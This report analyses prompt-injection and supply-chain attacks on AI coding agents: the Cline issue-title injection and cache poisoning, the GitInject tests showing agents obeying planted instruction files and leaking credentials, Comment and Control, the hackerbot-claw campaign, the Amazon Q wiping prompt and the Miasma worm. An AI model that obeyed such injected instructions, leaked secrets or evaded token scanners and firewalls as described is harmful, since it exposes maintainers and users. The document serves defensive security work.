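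If a project gives known contributors a shortcut, software outside the model has to verify who they are. Before Claude starts, the workflow can get the account from GitHub, check its permissions and stop if they are insufficient, so Claude never has to judge a name. For commits that someone other than the contributor may have pushed, the workflow can also require a valid signature from a key registered to the contributor. The permission check would have exposed the forgery in Manifold's test. The signature check would have too, if the developer whose name the researchers used had a registered key.

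Claude Code Action already worked roughly like this, with ordinary software checking the account before Claude read anything. RyotaK still got through because the software accepted a category of accounts when it should have accepted only specific ones. A project that wants a bot to trigger Claude could instead name that bot and confirm that it has write access. The workflows that automatically merged Dependabot's updates made a similar mistake, although GitHub had reported the identity correctly.

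Even a check without such errors can't detect a stolen account, as in the keyv and IronWorm attacks, or an account whose owner is lying about their identity. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent invented online personas to press a developer to accept malicious code. It is therefore safer to give known contributors a faster review than to let them skip review. A maintainer could put their pull requests at the front of the queue, or let their tests run without prior approval, and still have someone read the code before the merge.

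## Cline: from an issue title to a malicious release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers run as an extension to editors such as VS Code or as a command-line program. Its project used a second AI agent, Claude, to sort incoming issues. That workflow responded to anyone with a GitHub account, so an outsider could reach the agent without forging a name or exploiting a flaw in a permission check. In February 2026 someone used a publishing token, probably stolen through the workflow, to release an altered version of the command-line program. The two fullest accounts are *Clinejection* (2026) by Khan, the security researcher who found the weakness, and Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), which Cline published a week after the release.

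### From the issue title to the publishing credentials

Cline's maintainers added the workflow on 21 December 2025. Whenever someone opened an issue, the workflow started Claude through Anthropic's Claude Code Action to investigate the report and write a first reply. They had turned on the setting that lets anyone trigger the action and allowed Claude to run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages.

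The workflow copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt, so a stranger could put a prompt injection in the title. Khan's injection told Claude it had to install a helper package before continuing with the issue. Installing a package can run a script that comes with it, so the attacker's code would run before Claude could inspect it. The package could also seem to come from Cline's own repository, through the same GitHub feature that made the fake Rauch commit appear under the address of actions/checkout.

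This gave the attacker control of a temporary machine with few privileges. According to Rizwan, the job could read the repository and write to issues but could not push code. Khan adds that the only secret the attacker could access directly was Cline's key for Anthropic's models. The credentials for publishing Cline were in a separate job, which released a test version every night.

The two jobs shared a build cache, which stores files that jobs would otherwise have to download again, such as the outside packages a project depends on. On GitHub, any job that runs on a repository's default branch can write to that branch's cache, even if its workflow file has no caching instructions. Cline's nightly release job loaded its packages from this cache. An attacker who controlled the sorting job could therefore plant altered files for the release job to load, a technique called cache poisoning.

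GitHub does not let a job overwrite a cache entry, and the sorting job lacked permission to delete one, but Khan describes a way round this. Since 20 November 2025, GitHub has removed the least recently used entries as soon as a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB, rather than once a day. An attacker can fill the cache with junk until GitHub removes the genuine packages, then store altered ones under the same labels. The labels were predictable because the nightly job derived them from the operating system and a file in the public repository. Khan had already released a program, Cacheract, that automates these steps in a single run.

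At about 02:00 UTC, the nightly job would load the altered packages and run the attacker's code, which would have access to the credentials for npm and for two editor extension stores, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. These credentials also worked for Cline's regular releases. Both stores issue tokens for a publisher rather than for a single extension, and Cline used the same publisher for its nightly and regular versions. An npm token can be limited to one package, but Cline released both versions of its command-line program under the same package name.

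Cline told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval. That rule applied only within Cline's pipeline, and someone with the npm token could upload a release without using the pipeline.

### An unanswered report and an earlier attacker

Khan found the weakness in late December and reported it on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email to Cline's security address. He emailed again on 8 January, messaged Cline's chief executive on 18 January and sent a final email on 7 February. He received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. Cline later told him its slow response had been "unacceptable".

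Khan had tested only the first step. He ran the workflow in a copy of Cline's repository with his own Anthropic key, and Claude ran the planted code in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made. For the later steps, he relied on Cline's workflow files and his experience using Cacheract against other projects. This makes a strong case that the whole chain would have worked, but he did not steal Cline's credentials or publish a release.

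His copy of the repository was public, and someone else seems to have found it. Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), a forensic report produced with the help of Claude Code, describes a deleted issue recovered from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account called "glthub-actions", with an "l" in place of the first "i", had opened the issue in Cline's real repository at 03:51 UTC on 28 January, twelve days before Khan published. The title closely followed the wording of Khan's tests. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

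Bargury concludes that the attacker copied the method from Khan's test repository, and the similar wording supports this. But the attacker could have noticed Cline's workflow independently, since the security company Aikido had already publicly described this kind of misconfiguration.

Khan had been checking Cline's public pipeline records for signs of an attack. Several nightly releases failed between 31 January and 3 February, with a routine clean-up step ending without any output. Cacheract leaves this trace when its changes to the step go wrong, and Khan says legitimate failures of the step are extremely rare.

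The evidence about the attacker is therefore strong for some steps and thin for others:

| Step | What Khan showed | Evidence about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Make Claude run outside code | Worked in every test on a copy of the repository | Issue with a matching title, 28 January |
| Poison the cache | Cline's workflow files allowed it; the tool had worked elsewhere | Traces of Cacheract, 31 January to 3 February |
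| Steal the credentials | The nightly job had access to them | Anonymous claim on 10 February; use of the npm token on 17 February |
| Publish a release | The tokens permitted it | Version 2.3.0 on npm |

The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) describes Khan's attack sequence and adds that "this is exactly what happened". That sequence is the most likely explanation, but the evidence does not prove it. Rizwan explains what an attacker could do with an issue title but does not identify an issue that was used this way. Bargury found the issue but presents no record of how Claude responded to it, and he could not recover the script that the planted package would have run.

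Bargury also attributes the release to glthub-actions with high confidence. His evidence connects that account to the issue, but not to the upload to npm nearly three weeks later, so one person could have stolen the token and another used it. He dates the theft to the minute the issue appeared, which is probably too early, because the token was in the nightly job and the next scheduled run was about 22 hours later.

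The attacker's motive is also uncertain. The day before the issue appeared, the same account attacked a repository that the monitoring company New Relic had set up for outside researchers to test. Bargury infers that the account belonged to a bug hunter and that the Cline release was a demonstration. The harmless contents of the release fit that explanation, but nobody has publicly identified the person behind the account.

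### How the npm token survived the repair

After Khan's disclosure, Cline began to rotate its credentials, which means replacing them and revoking the old ones. It succeeded with the tokens for both extension stores. On npm, according to Rizwan, someone deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline then checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one.

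Rizwan does not explain why the page omitted it. One possibility is that the token belonged to a user account rather than the organisation, since npm's record of the malicious release lists the user account "clinebotorg" as its publisher.

On 10 February an anonymous sender told Khan that they had working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline, and Khan forwarded the warning to the company. The OpenVSX claim conflicts with Cline's statement that it had replaced that token the day before, but the npm claim fits what happened a week later.

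Cline told Khan on 11 February that it had revoked every earlier token. It had also audited all its releases since 21 December and found no unauthorised ones. The audit appears to have been correct, but it could only show that nobody had yet used the credentials to publish. Cline needed to test the npm token to find out whether it still worked. Its new procedure requires staff to check the credential itself after a rotation, not just a management page.

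Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that Cline rotated the credentials a second time on 11 February. In its later correction to Khan, Cline mentions only the rotation on 9 February. Either way, the old npm token was still valid on 17 February, when someone used it. Cline then acknowledged that Khan had been right to doubt the rotation.

### Eight hours on npm

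Version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program appeared on npm at 11:26 UTC on 17 February. The only changes were the version number and an added instruction that also installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent that can run commands and work with files on its owner's computer. According to Rizwan, the Cline program itself was identical to the previous version.

StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the release 14 minutes later, according to the company's report, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). Earlier releases had come from Cline's build pipeline with a signed record of origin, but a user account had uploaded this one without such a record. Cline published a clean version at 19:23 and marked the malicious one as deprecated at 19:30, about eight hours after it appeared. Deprecation makes npm show a warning but does not delete the files. *Supply Chain Attack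 targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) reports that they were still available the next day.

Likhith puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. The number of machines and people behind them is unknown, although The Next Web reported the figure as "roughly 4,000 developer systems". An automated build may download the same package many times, and not every download leads to an installation. Plate gives 418,545 downloads of the package for the month to 17 February, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours. The release therefore seems to have drawn little more than Cline's ordinary download traffic. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so some machines did install it as a result.

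The only documented effect on users is this unwanted installation. Rizwan says the release delivered no malicious code and that nobody accessed user data. Cline's official advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), has a low severity rating.

Security companies disagreed about how much danger OpenClaw posed to users who received it. Likhith warned that it gave an attacker a lasting way into the machine, because it runs in the background and can read passwords and keys. Plate, who works for Endor Labs, noted that the release never started this background service. He thought the attack looked more like a prank and saw no need for users to replace their credentials. Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline, advised users to replace them. All three companies sell protection against malicious packages. Plate's assessment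 fits the evidence better, because the added instruction only installed OpenClaw, while Likhith describes what it can do once it is running.

Bargury objected to the low rating and thought the incident was as severe as an incident can be. The rating is reasonable for the effect of version 2.3.0 on its users, but it does not reflect the access the attacker had. The token used to publish that version would also have let the attacker publish malware. If the attacker also had working tokens for the extension stores before 9 February, a malicious extension could have reached far more people, since Cline had recently announced five million installations and many editors update extensions automatically. Cline's audit found no unauthorised releases in either store.

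### Where Cline could have broken the chain

The most reliable single fix would have been to stop the nightly release job from using the shared cache. An attacker could still have taken over the sorting job and stolen the Anthropic key, but would have had no known route from there to the publishing credentials. This fix does not depend on Claude recognising a malicious title, and would have added only a few minutes to the build. Cline's regular release job already worked without the cache, and the company removed the cache from the nightly job on 9 February.

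Preventing Claude from running commands or changing files would have stopped the attack earlier, and Khan also recommends this. An agent can sort issues without doing either. Rizwan now compares Cline's setup to giving every GitHub user access to a shell. However, the restriction works only if the software around Claude enforces it, and RyotaK's bypasses show that it doesn't always do so.

Cline could also have let only people with write access trigger the workflow. By the time the hostile issue appeared, Anthropic had fixed the flaw that let any GitHub App bypass that check. But restricting access would have defeated the workflow's purpose, which was to answer the public. Snyk recommends never copying text such as issue titles directly into a prompt. That might not have been enough, because an agent that sorts issues still has to read them, and an injection can work wherever the agent reads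 them.

If Cline had published its nightly test versions under separate package names and publisher accounts, the attacker could still have released a malicious nightly version, but not one that reached Cline's regular users.

Cline had already closed the route through the cache by 17 February, so the release was possible only because the stolen npm token still worked. Either revoking the token or changing Cline's npm settings would have prevented it. Likhith and Plate both note that the project already used trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a short-lived credential from the project's own pipeline instead of a stored token. Cline had apparently left the older method enabled, so npm still accepted the stolen token. The company now publishes to npm only through its pipeline. An attacker can no longer steal a token and keep it for later use, but could still get malicious code published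 through the pipeline itself, as happened with keyv.

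## Tests of prompt injection against agents in build pipelines

The attack on Cline went through one agent in one badly configured workflow. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven prompt injection attacks on five workflows built on Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Cline's own agent. For each run, the team's program, also called GitInject, creates a new GitHub repository, installs the workflow, submits a hostile pull request or issue and waits for GitHub to run the agent. It then checks the result, for instance whether an access token has appeared in a comment, and deletes the repository. No one had to approve a run before the agent started.

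### Real runs and simulated ones

Earlier tests of agents usually simulate the tools, so when the agent asks to run a command, the test program returns a prepared reply. In a build pipeline, an inaccurate reply can change whether an attack works. For example, GitHub's standard component for downloading a repository, actions/checkout, by default leaves the pipeline's access token in a settings file on the build machine. An agent that obeys an injected instruction to read this file gets a working token. A simulated machine has no such file, so the test program records a failed attack even though the agent obeyed.

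Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators with live runs of the same 69 tests, of which 14 succeeded live. The best simulator, AgentDojo, missed ten of the 14 and predicted success for eight of the 55 that failed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted failure every time, so they missed all 14. They still matched the live results more often than AgentDojo did (80% against 74%) because most attacks failed. The researchers had chosen most of the underlying tasks to exercise features that simulators lack, so the error rates would probably be lower on a broader set.

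Live runs also ruled out a false alarm. The team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think up attacks, and one of them hid instructions in the error message of a failing test, where an agent that repairs broken builds would read them. This worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but the workflow never started from an outsider's account. It depends on information that GitHub leaves out when a pull request comes from a fork, which is an outsider's copy of the repository.

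### Results by model and by route

The team counted an attack on a workflow as successful if it worked against at least one of the models they tested there. By that measure, 15 of 23 combinations of attack and workflow succeeded. Agents leaked credentials in five of ten, overlooked a planted flaw in five of six, and revealed the owner's private repositories in one of three. All four of the remaining attacks succeeded in using a very long pull request to run up the owner's bill for the model. Each such pull request cost an estimated $1.11, which is a nuisance for most organisations.

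The results differ more sharply by the route the injected text took. This table from Isbarov and colleagues leaves out the billing attack and Cline's workflow:

| Model | Attacks that worked through pull request or issue text | Attacks that worked through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
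| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every instruction in the text of a pull request or issue, but seven obeyed both instruction files. The newest Claude and GPT models in the test resisted the files, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini tested, obeyed them, so a maintainer can't count on the next model to solve the problem.

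The team ran each attack five times per model and got the same result every time. With only five runs, though, an attack that always failed could still have a success rate as high as 43%. The exact wording seems to matter little, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ten rephrased versions of two attacks all worked when placed in the instruction file and all failed when placed in the pull request's description.

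### How an instruction file gets ahead of the review

In one of the attacks, a pull request added code to protect a website's forms from forged requests. The time this code took to compare secret tokens leaked information about them. The pull request also added a CLAUDE.md file with a claim that a separate security team reviewed such comparisons and an instruction not to flag them. Claude called the comparison appropriate in its review and raised only points unrelated to security. Without the file, Claude found the flaw.

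A rule in the instruction file can narrow the review before the model has looked at any code. The workflow first downloads the repository as it would look after the merge, including any file the pull request adds. When the agent starts, the harness finds the instruction file and loads it as guidance from the operator, meaning whoever set up the agent. Claude Code Action tells the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md, and the tools for Codex and Gemini treat their own files in much the same way. The pull request's title and description come later, in the task prompt, which ranks below the operator's guidance.

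This process doesn't check who wrote the file or whether anyone has merged it, and the model cannot distinguish the file from the owner's instructions. Attackers have also planted such files on developers' machines, but here the file arrives with the change under review. Isbarov and colleagues isolated the file's effect by putting the same instructions in the description and in the instruction file. An instruction to steal the key for Google's models failed with all three Gemini models when it was in the description, but worked every time when it was in GEMINI.md. Across the seven models that obeyed instruction files, the file worked in all fourteen comparisons and the description in four.

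Vendors can't simply demote these files, since agents need some way to learn a project's real conventions. But vendors could stop loading the files from unmerged changes.

### Which defences changed the results

The team then repeated the nine attacks that arrive by pull request, along with five ordinary reviews, under different defences:

| Defence | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Ordinary reviews completed, of 5 |
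|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Keep the access token out of the settings file | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 3 | 4 |
| The three measures above together | 2 | 4 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| All four measures | 0 | 3 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |

The first measure takes one line in the workflow file and had no drawbacks in these tests. Restricting tools stopped the thefts that relied on running commands, but it cannot stop an attack that aims only to keep the reviewer silent about a flaw. Removing the agent's power to merge cannot stop that attack either, because the misleading review still appears and a person who relies on it may merge the change.

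Running the agent only for trusted authors blocked all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders. It also means that outsiders' code, which most needs checking, gets no automated review. Requiring a maintainer to approve each run has a similar drawback, and once the maintainer approves, the agent is as exposed as before.

Removing Markdown files worked fairly well, but it also hides legitimate documentation changes from the reviewer and covers only today's main format. Google's tool already loads custom commands from another type of file, which the team did not test as an attack route.

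### Comment and Control

SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes attacks that the security engineer Aonan Guan published in April 2026 under the name Comment and Control. He worked with two researchers from Johns Hopkins University. They put their injections in titles, issues and comments. Most models in GitInject resisted injections placed there.

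A pull request's title alone made Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review collect credentials and publish them as a "security finding". Google's Gemini CLI Action publicly posted the API key for its own model on an issue. To attack GitHub's Copilot agent, the attacker hid instructions in a part of an issue that GitHub does not display. This attack also required a maintainer to assign the issue to Copilot, and the maintainer could see only a harmless request.

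ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a copy of Guan's post, describes how the attack got past three further protections in Copilot. GitHub strips secrets from the environment in which Copilot's commands run, but other processes on the same machine still held them. GitHub also scans Copilot's commits for tokens, but the agent had encoded them, so the scanner missed them. The firewall limits which addresses the agent can reach, but it has to let Copilot push to GitHub, and the secrets were sent out through Copilot's own pull request.

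All three vendors confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, paid $100 and blocked the one program the attack had used to read the secrets. It also said the tool was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Google paid $1,337 and added protective instructions to Gemini's prompt. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue it could not reproduce. After Guan showed from Copilot's code that the product was supposed to prevent this, GitHub reopened the report and paid $500, but called the problem an architectural limitation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, none of them published an advisory, so people running older versions had no warning.

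Guan told SecurityWeek that neither Anthropic's fix nor Google's dealt with the underlying problem, because the agents kept tools they did not need. He had not tried to fully bypass Anthropic's fix. GitInject's results support his view on credential theft, where restricting tools helped but blocking a single program leaves other ways to read the same secrets. Tool restrictions may also explain why his attack on Claude worked when similar ones in GitInject failed. The Claude workflow in GitInject allowed only a few commands for handling pull requests, while the security reviewer that Guan attacked had no such limit.

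### How common vulnerable workflows are

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, searched 13,392 public workflows that use AI. Their program traces whether text from an outsider can reach a model and then affect what the workflow does. It flagged 519 workflows. The researchers read these, without attacking them, and judged 496 exploitable, or 3.7% of all the workflows searched. The 496 were in 440 repositories.

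In 393 of the 496, the workflow uses GitHub's ai-inference component, which sends a prompt to a model and returns its answer, so most of the 496 contain no agent in the usual sense. The model has no tools, but if a later script acts on its answer, an attacker who can influence the answer can also influence the script. The remedy here is fairly simple, since the script can reject any answer that is not on a fixed list, such as the project's issue labels.

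Claude Code Action accounted for 13 of the vulnerable workflows, though 5,212 in the collection use it. About half of the 795 that use ai-inference were vulnerable. Claude Code Action has a permission check that is on by default, while ai-inference has no permission check. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 AI components and found that only 21 offered any control over who could trigger them. Few maintainers add their own controls. In 881 workflows, an outsider's text could reach something sensitive. The component protected 335 of these and a condition in the workflow itself protected 56, with some protected by both.

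The 3.7% figure excludes the most successful attack in GitInject, because the search covered hostile text in issues, pull requests and commit details but not instruction files. The true share of workflows open to some form of injection could be much higher.

An organisation also cannot infer its own risk from GitInject's success rates. GitHub's ordinary trigger for pull requests withholds the repository's secrets when the request comes from a fork, while another trigger, pull_request_target, supplies them. Isbarov and colleagues switched Gemini's workflow to pull_request_target so that it would have a key for its model. They tested Claude and Codex under the ordinary trigger and do not explain how those agents got their keys. An outsider may therefore be unable to start the same reviewer at an organisation that keeps GitHub's defaults. Guan's attack on Claude also depends on the workflow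 having access to secrets, since it arrives in a pull request. His attack on Gemini used an issue, and the restriction on forks does not apply to issues.

Permissions and platform also affect whether an attack works. Gemini's workflow kept the access token out of the settings file where actions/checkout normally stores it, so an attack that reads that file would fail even if the model followed the injected instructions. A different attack on the same workflow found the token in a temporary folder. The team also tried two Claude attacks in workflows it wrote for GitLab and Hugging Face. Injection through instruction files worked on both platforms. Stealing a token through the pull request's description worked in all five attempts on Hugging Face but failed every time on GitHub and GitLab.

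The rates are most useful to an organisation whose workflow closely matches one of those tested and runs automatically when outsiders trigger it. Such an organisation can expect an attack that worked five times out of five to work again. Five failures are weaker evidence that the workflow is safe, because an attacker can reword the text and open another pull request.

### hackerbot-claw: seven targets and one AI reviewer

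In February 2026 a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking build pipelines. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, traced its attacks on seven repositories between 21 February and 2 March. Only one of the seven relied on fooling an AI system:

| Target | Method | Outcome |
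|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Pipeline ran the outsider's code | Access token stolen |
| Akri | Any user could start a script from the pull request | Code ran |
| Trivy | Pipeline ran the outsider's code | Access token stolen, repository taken over |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Command hidden in a branch name | Code probably ran |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | Command hidden in a file name | Code probably ran |
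| RustPython | Command hidden in a branch name | Command started but failed |
| ambient-code's platform | Altered CLAUDE.md | Claude refused |

Sharma infers the Microsoft and Datadog results partly from pauses of more than two minutes in the build logs. He co-founded StepSecurity, which sells a product that blocks the kind of outside connection these attacks used. His totals for successful attacks also vary within the same article. The full campaign was probably somewhat larger, since sysdesign-wiki counts 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories. The issues included the injections against Datadog's sorting workflow.

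The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used program for finding security flaws. Nineteen minutes after the pipeline ran the attacker's code, someone used a stolen personal access token to push a commit directly to the repository. They also made the repository private, deleted years of releases and published a suspicious editor extension. Cohen's *Hackerbot-Claw* (2026) reports that the extension used developers' own AI coding tools to steal credentials. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) reports that GitHub has since removed the attacker's account.

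At ambient-code, the attacker used the method that had worked so well in GitInject. The project's workflow let any GitHub user start a review and gave the review write permission and access to secrets, against Anthropic's advice. The attacker's first pull request replaced the project's CLAUDE.md with instructions to deface the README, commit the change and post a comment approving the pull request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to follow them and opened its review with a warning about the injection. The attacker tried again with instructions that looked more like ordinary review guidelines, but Claude refused those too and advised against merging.

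This was a much easier test than GitInject's. Both files contained instructions for Claude to make commits that had nothing to do with reviewing code, and Claude could see in the change that the first file removed 109 lines of real documentation. GitInject's file only instructed Claude to leave one kind of flaw to another team, which a real project might well do. GitInject did not test Sonnet 4.6, so these two cases don't show whether it would have missed the flaw.

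The workflow at ambient-code also allowed Claude only to read pull requests and issues and to post comments. If Claude had obeyed the injected instructions, it could have posted the false approval but could not have changed the README.

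## Tampered AI coding tools and instruction files

The injections in GitInject and hackerbot-claw's campaign reached agents through text that outsiders submitted to a project. Attackers have also altered the coding tools that programmers install, and planted instruction files that unaltered tools follow.

### The wiping prompt in Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that many programmers use as a VS Code extension. In July 2025, an attacker changed the official extension to include a prompt instructing the agent to delete the user's files.

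In two security bulletins that month, Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud division, described how the attacker got in. Its build service ran code from unapproved pull requests to the extension's public repository, which let the attacker read a GitHub access token from the build machine's memory. The build only needed to read the repository, but the token could also write to it. The attacker used the token to commit the prompt, and Amazon's release process packaged it into version 1.84.0 of the extension.

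As well as targeting local files, the prompt told the agent to use any Amazon credentials on the machine to delete cloud servers, stored data and user accounts. The added code would have started the agent with its requests for confirmation switched off. Amazon had already sent customers the altered version, but according to the company, a syntax error in the attacker's code prevented it from running, and "no customer resources were impacted". If so, the prompt never reached the agent, and nobody knows whether the agent would have obeyed it. Someone claiming responsibility told the news site 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's poor security.

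### The false Claude Code extension

Cursor makes a code editor based on VS Code and runs its own marketplace for extensions. For about 11 hours on 29 October 2026, the marketplace supplied altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension under the real extension ID. Cursor first named version 2.1.313 as malicious and later added 2.1.312.

According to Cursor's own investigation, reported by Rojas (2026) in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, the intrusion began with a supplier, Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies. Fireworks exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it. The key could only read files in a storage area that the two companies shared. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026) adds that these files were records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from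 2025, and some still contained credentials. The attacker used those credentials to get into several of Cursor's internal services. Data from those services included another credential, which let the attacker put files directly into the cache that served the marketplace's extensions.

Cursor had limited the key to reading files, as least privilege requires, but those files held other keys, which led to write access. Cursor says the exposed credentials affected fewer than 0.01% of its customers, but that was enough for the attacker to continue. Developers sometimes paste secrets into agent sessions, so a company that stores the sessions has to protect them as carefully as it protects passwords.

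Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* describes the altered extension, based on an analysis by Phorion, a Mac security company. The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, before the user had done anything with Claude. It added the attacker's key for SSH, a standard way to log in to a computer remotely, and opened a connection to the attacker's server through which the attacker could log in. It also set itself to restart with the machine. It sent the attacker details such as the computer's name, the user's Git email address and the names, but not the values, of up to 40 stored settings that looked like passwords or keys. Phorion's chief executive, Calum Hall, noted that the attacker could use the names alone to decide which machines to target first.

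The attack only partly worked. The attacker's key works only if the computer's SSH service is running, and on most machines the code failed to turn it on. On Macs, the code checked the service without administrator rights, got an error and skipped the next step. On Windows, it called a Unix program that Windows normally lacks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, estensione falsa su Cursor installava backdoor SSH* (2026). Cursor adds that the extension usually lacked the administrator rights it needed to turn on the service. But if a Mac's owner had already enabled remote login, the key was ready to use. Even where login was impossible, the code installed itself and sent its report.

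Cursor said at most 5,000 users were affected. That is an upper limit on how many people received the build, so it doesn't show how many machines the attacker could enter. The company also said it had no evidence of tampering with the official distribution and that Anthropic had not developed the malicious version. Help Net Security initially reported that the build was on Open VSX, a public marketplace that Cursor also uses, but Rojas writes that the attack did not compromise Open VSX.

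Cursor removed the build, closed the marketplace while it checked the other extensions, and had a cloud provider shut down the attacker's server. Cursor last detected malicious activity on 1 November. Uninstalling the extension was not enough, because the malicious code had left separate programs behind.

### Tampering before and after the release

The two attacks differ most in where the attacker made the change:

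| | Amazon Q, July 2025 | False Claude Code extension, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Route in | A build token with too many permissions | A supplier's exposed key, then stolen internal credentials |
| What the attacker changed | Source code, which Amazon then released | Copies of the finished extension in Cursor's cache |
| Intended effect | Make the agent delete files and cloud resources | Give the attacker lasting remote access |
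| Result | Failed because of a syntax error, according to Amazon | Sent data from users' machines; remote login failed on most |
| Company's statement | No customer resources affected | At most 5,000 users affected; Anthropic did not make the build |

Users could not have detected either one from the publisher's name. Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, told Help Net Security that checking the name "doesn't help when the publisher is real". He recommends monitoring what an extension does, since a coding assistant has no reason to install SSH keys.

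A cryptographic signature from Anthropic could have exposed the fake Claude Code extension if the editor had checked the signature and refused a file that didn't match. The same check would not have helped with Amazon Q, because Amazon itself built and published the altered version. Amazon needed to stop the change earlier, by giving the build a read-only token or by requiring someone to approve every change before release.

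In September 2026, the company Air Security published Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how coding agents install plugins. Plugin marketplaces often pin a plugin to one reviewed version by specifying its commit hash, a 40-character identifier for an exact snapshot of the code. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains that Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot requested the pinned snapshot but did not check what they received. A Git branch can have a name that looks exactly like a commit hash, and if the two conflict, Git uses the branch. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore substitute unreviewed code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. Google's Gemini CLI had a similar flaw in a later step. Pinning protects users only if the agent compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ. Anthropic and OpenAI had added this check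 by 21 September. Microsoft had not, and Google declined to because it was retiring the Gemini CLI.

### Miasma: settings files that start malware

An attacker can also plant files in the folder where the tool works, without changing the tool itself. Settings files can contain commands that the tool's own software runs at a set moment, such as the start of a session, without any decision by the model. Instruction files contain text that the model reads but may refuse to follow. The Miasma worm, a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, used both kinds of file in June 2026.

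SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes commits that added a large program for stealing cloud, GitHub and npm credentials, along with several small files to launch it. The settings files for Claude Code and VS Code worked as they had in Mini Shai-Hulud's April wave, and Miasma added a similar one for Gemini CLI. The Cursor method depended on the agent agreeing to run the program, so the worm added a project rule that described running it as a necessary part of setup.

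SafeDep found 123 repositories that contained the settings files for both Claude Code and Gemini CLI. The true number is probably higher, since GitHub's code search covers only default branches. Five of the infected repositories belonged to a software developer in Bucharest, who describes the attack in *The Bot That Never Was* (Florescu, 2026). The worm reached all five within 49 seconds on the night of 3 June, using a forged bot name. GitHub suspended his account, so he couldn't remove the files himself, and on 6 June people could still download the malware from his repositories. His npm tokens had already expired, so the worm couldn't publish altered versions of his packages.

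Two days after the attack on Florescu, the worm reached Microsoft. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) traces a malicious commit in the Azure/durabletask repository to a contributor's compromised account. Attackers had used the same account to attack the project's Python package on 19 May. Kurmi, who writes for StepSecurity, thinks Microsoft may not have replaced all the stolen credentials, though he also considers whether attackers stole credentials a second time or forged the author's name. The commit message described a code change, but the commit changed no source code. It also carried a false date from 2020 and a tag that kept the build pipeline from running.

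Hours later, GitHub disabled 73 repositories across four Microsoft organisations in 105 seconds. Kurmi documents a malicious commit in only one of them, and SafeDep's list includes only one more. GitHub may have disabled the rest because the worm had hit them too, as Florescu writes, or only because the same account could have reached them.

The shutdown also disrupted customers' deployments. One of the 73 repositories contained the component that many customers use to deploy programs to Azure Functions, a Microsoft cloud service. Their pipelines could no longer download it, and more than 20 developers reported failed deployments within hours. Microsoft first told them that the repository had violated a GitHub policy. Twelve minutes later it changed the explanation to an "internal management issue", which gave customers no indication that malware might be involved.

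Kurmi and SafeDep both write that opening an infected folder is enough to run the malware. But according to The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked Into Running It* (2026), settings files of this kind make Claude Code first ask whether the user trusts the folder. This may not help much in practice, because a developer who wants to work on a well-known Microsoft project has good reason to answer yes, and a regular contributor has probably done so already.

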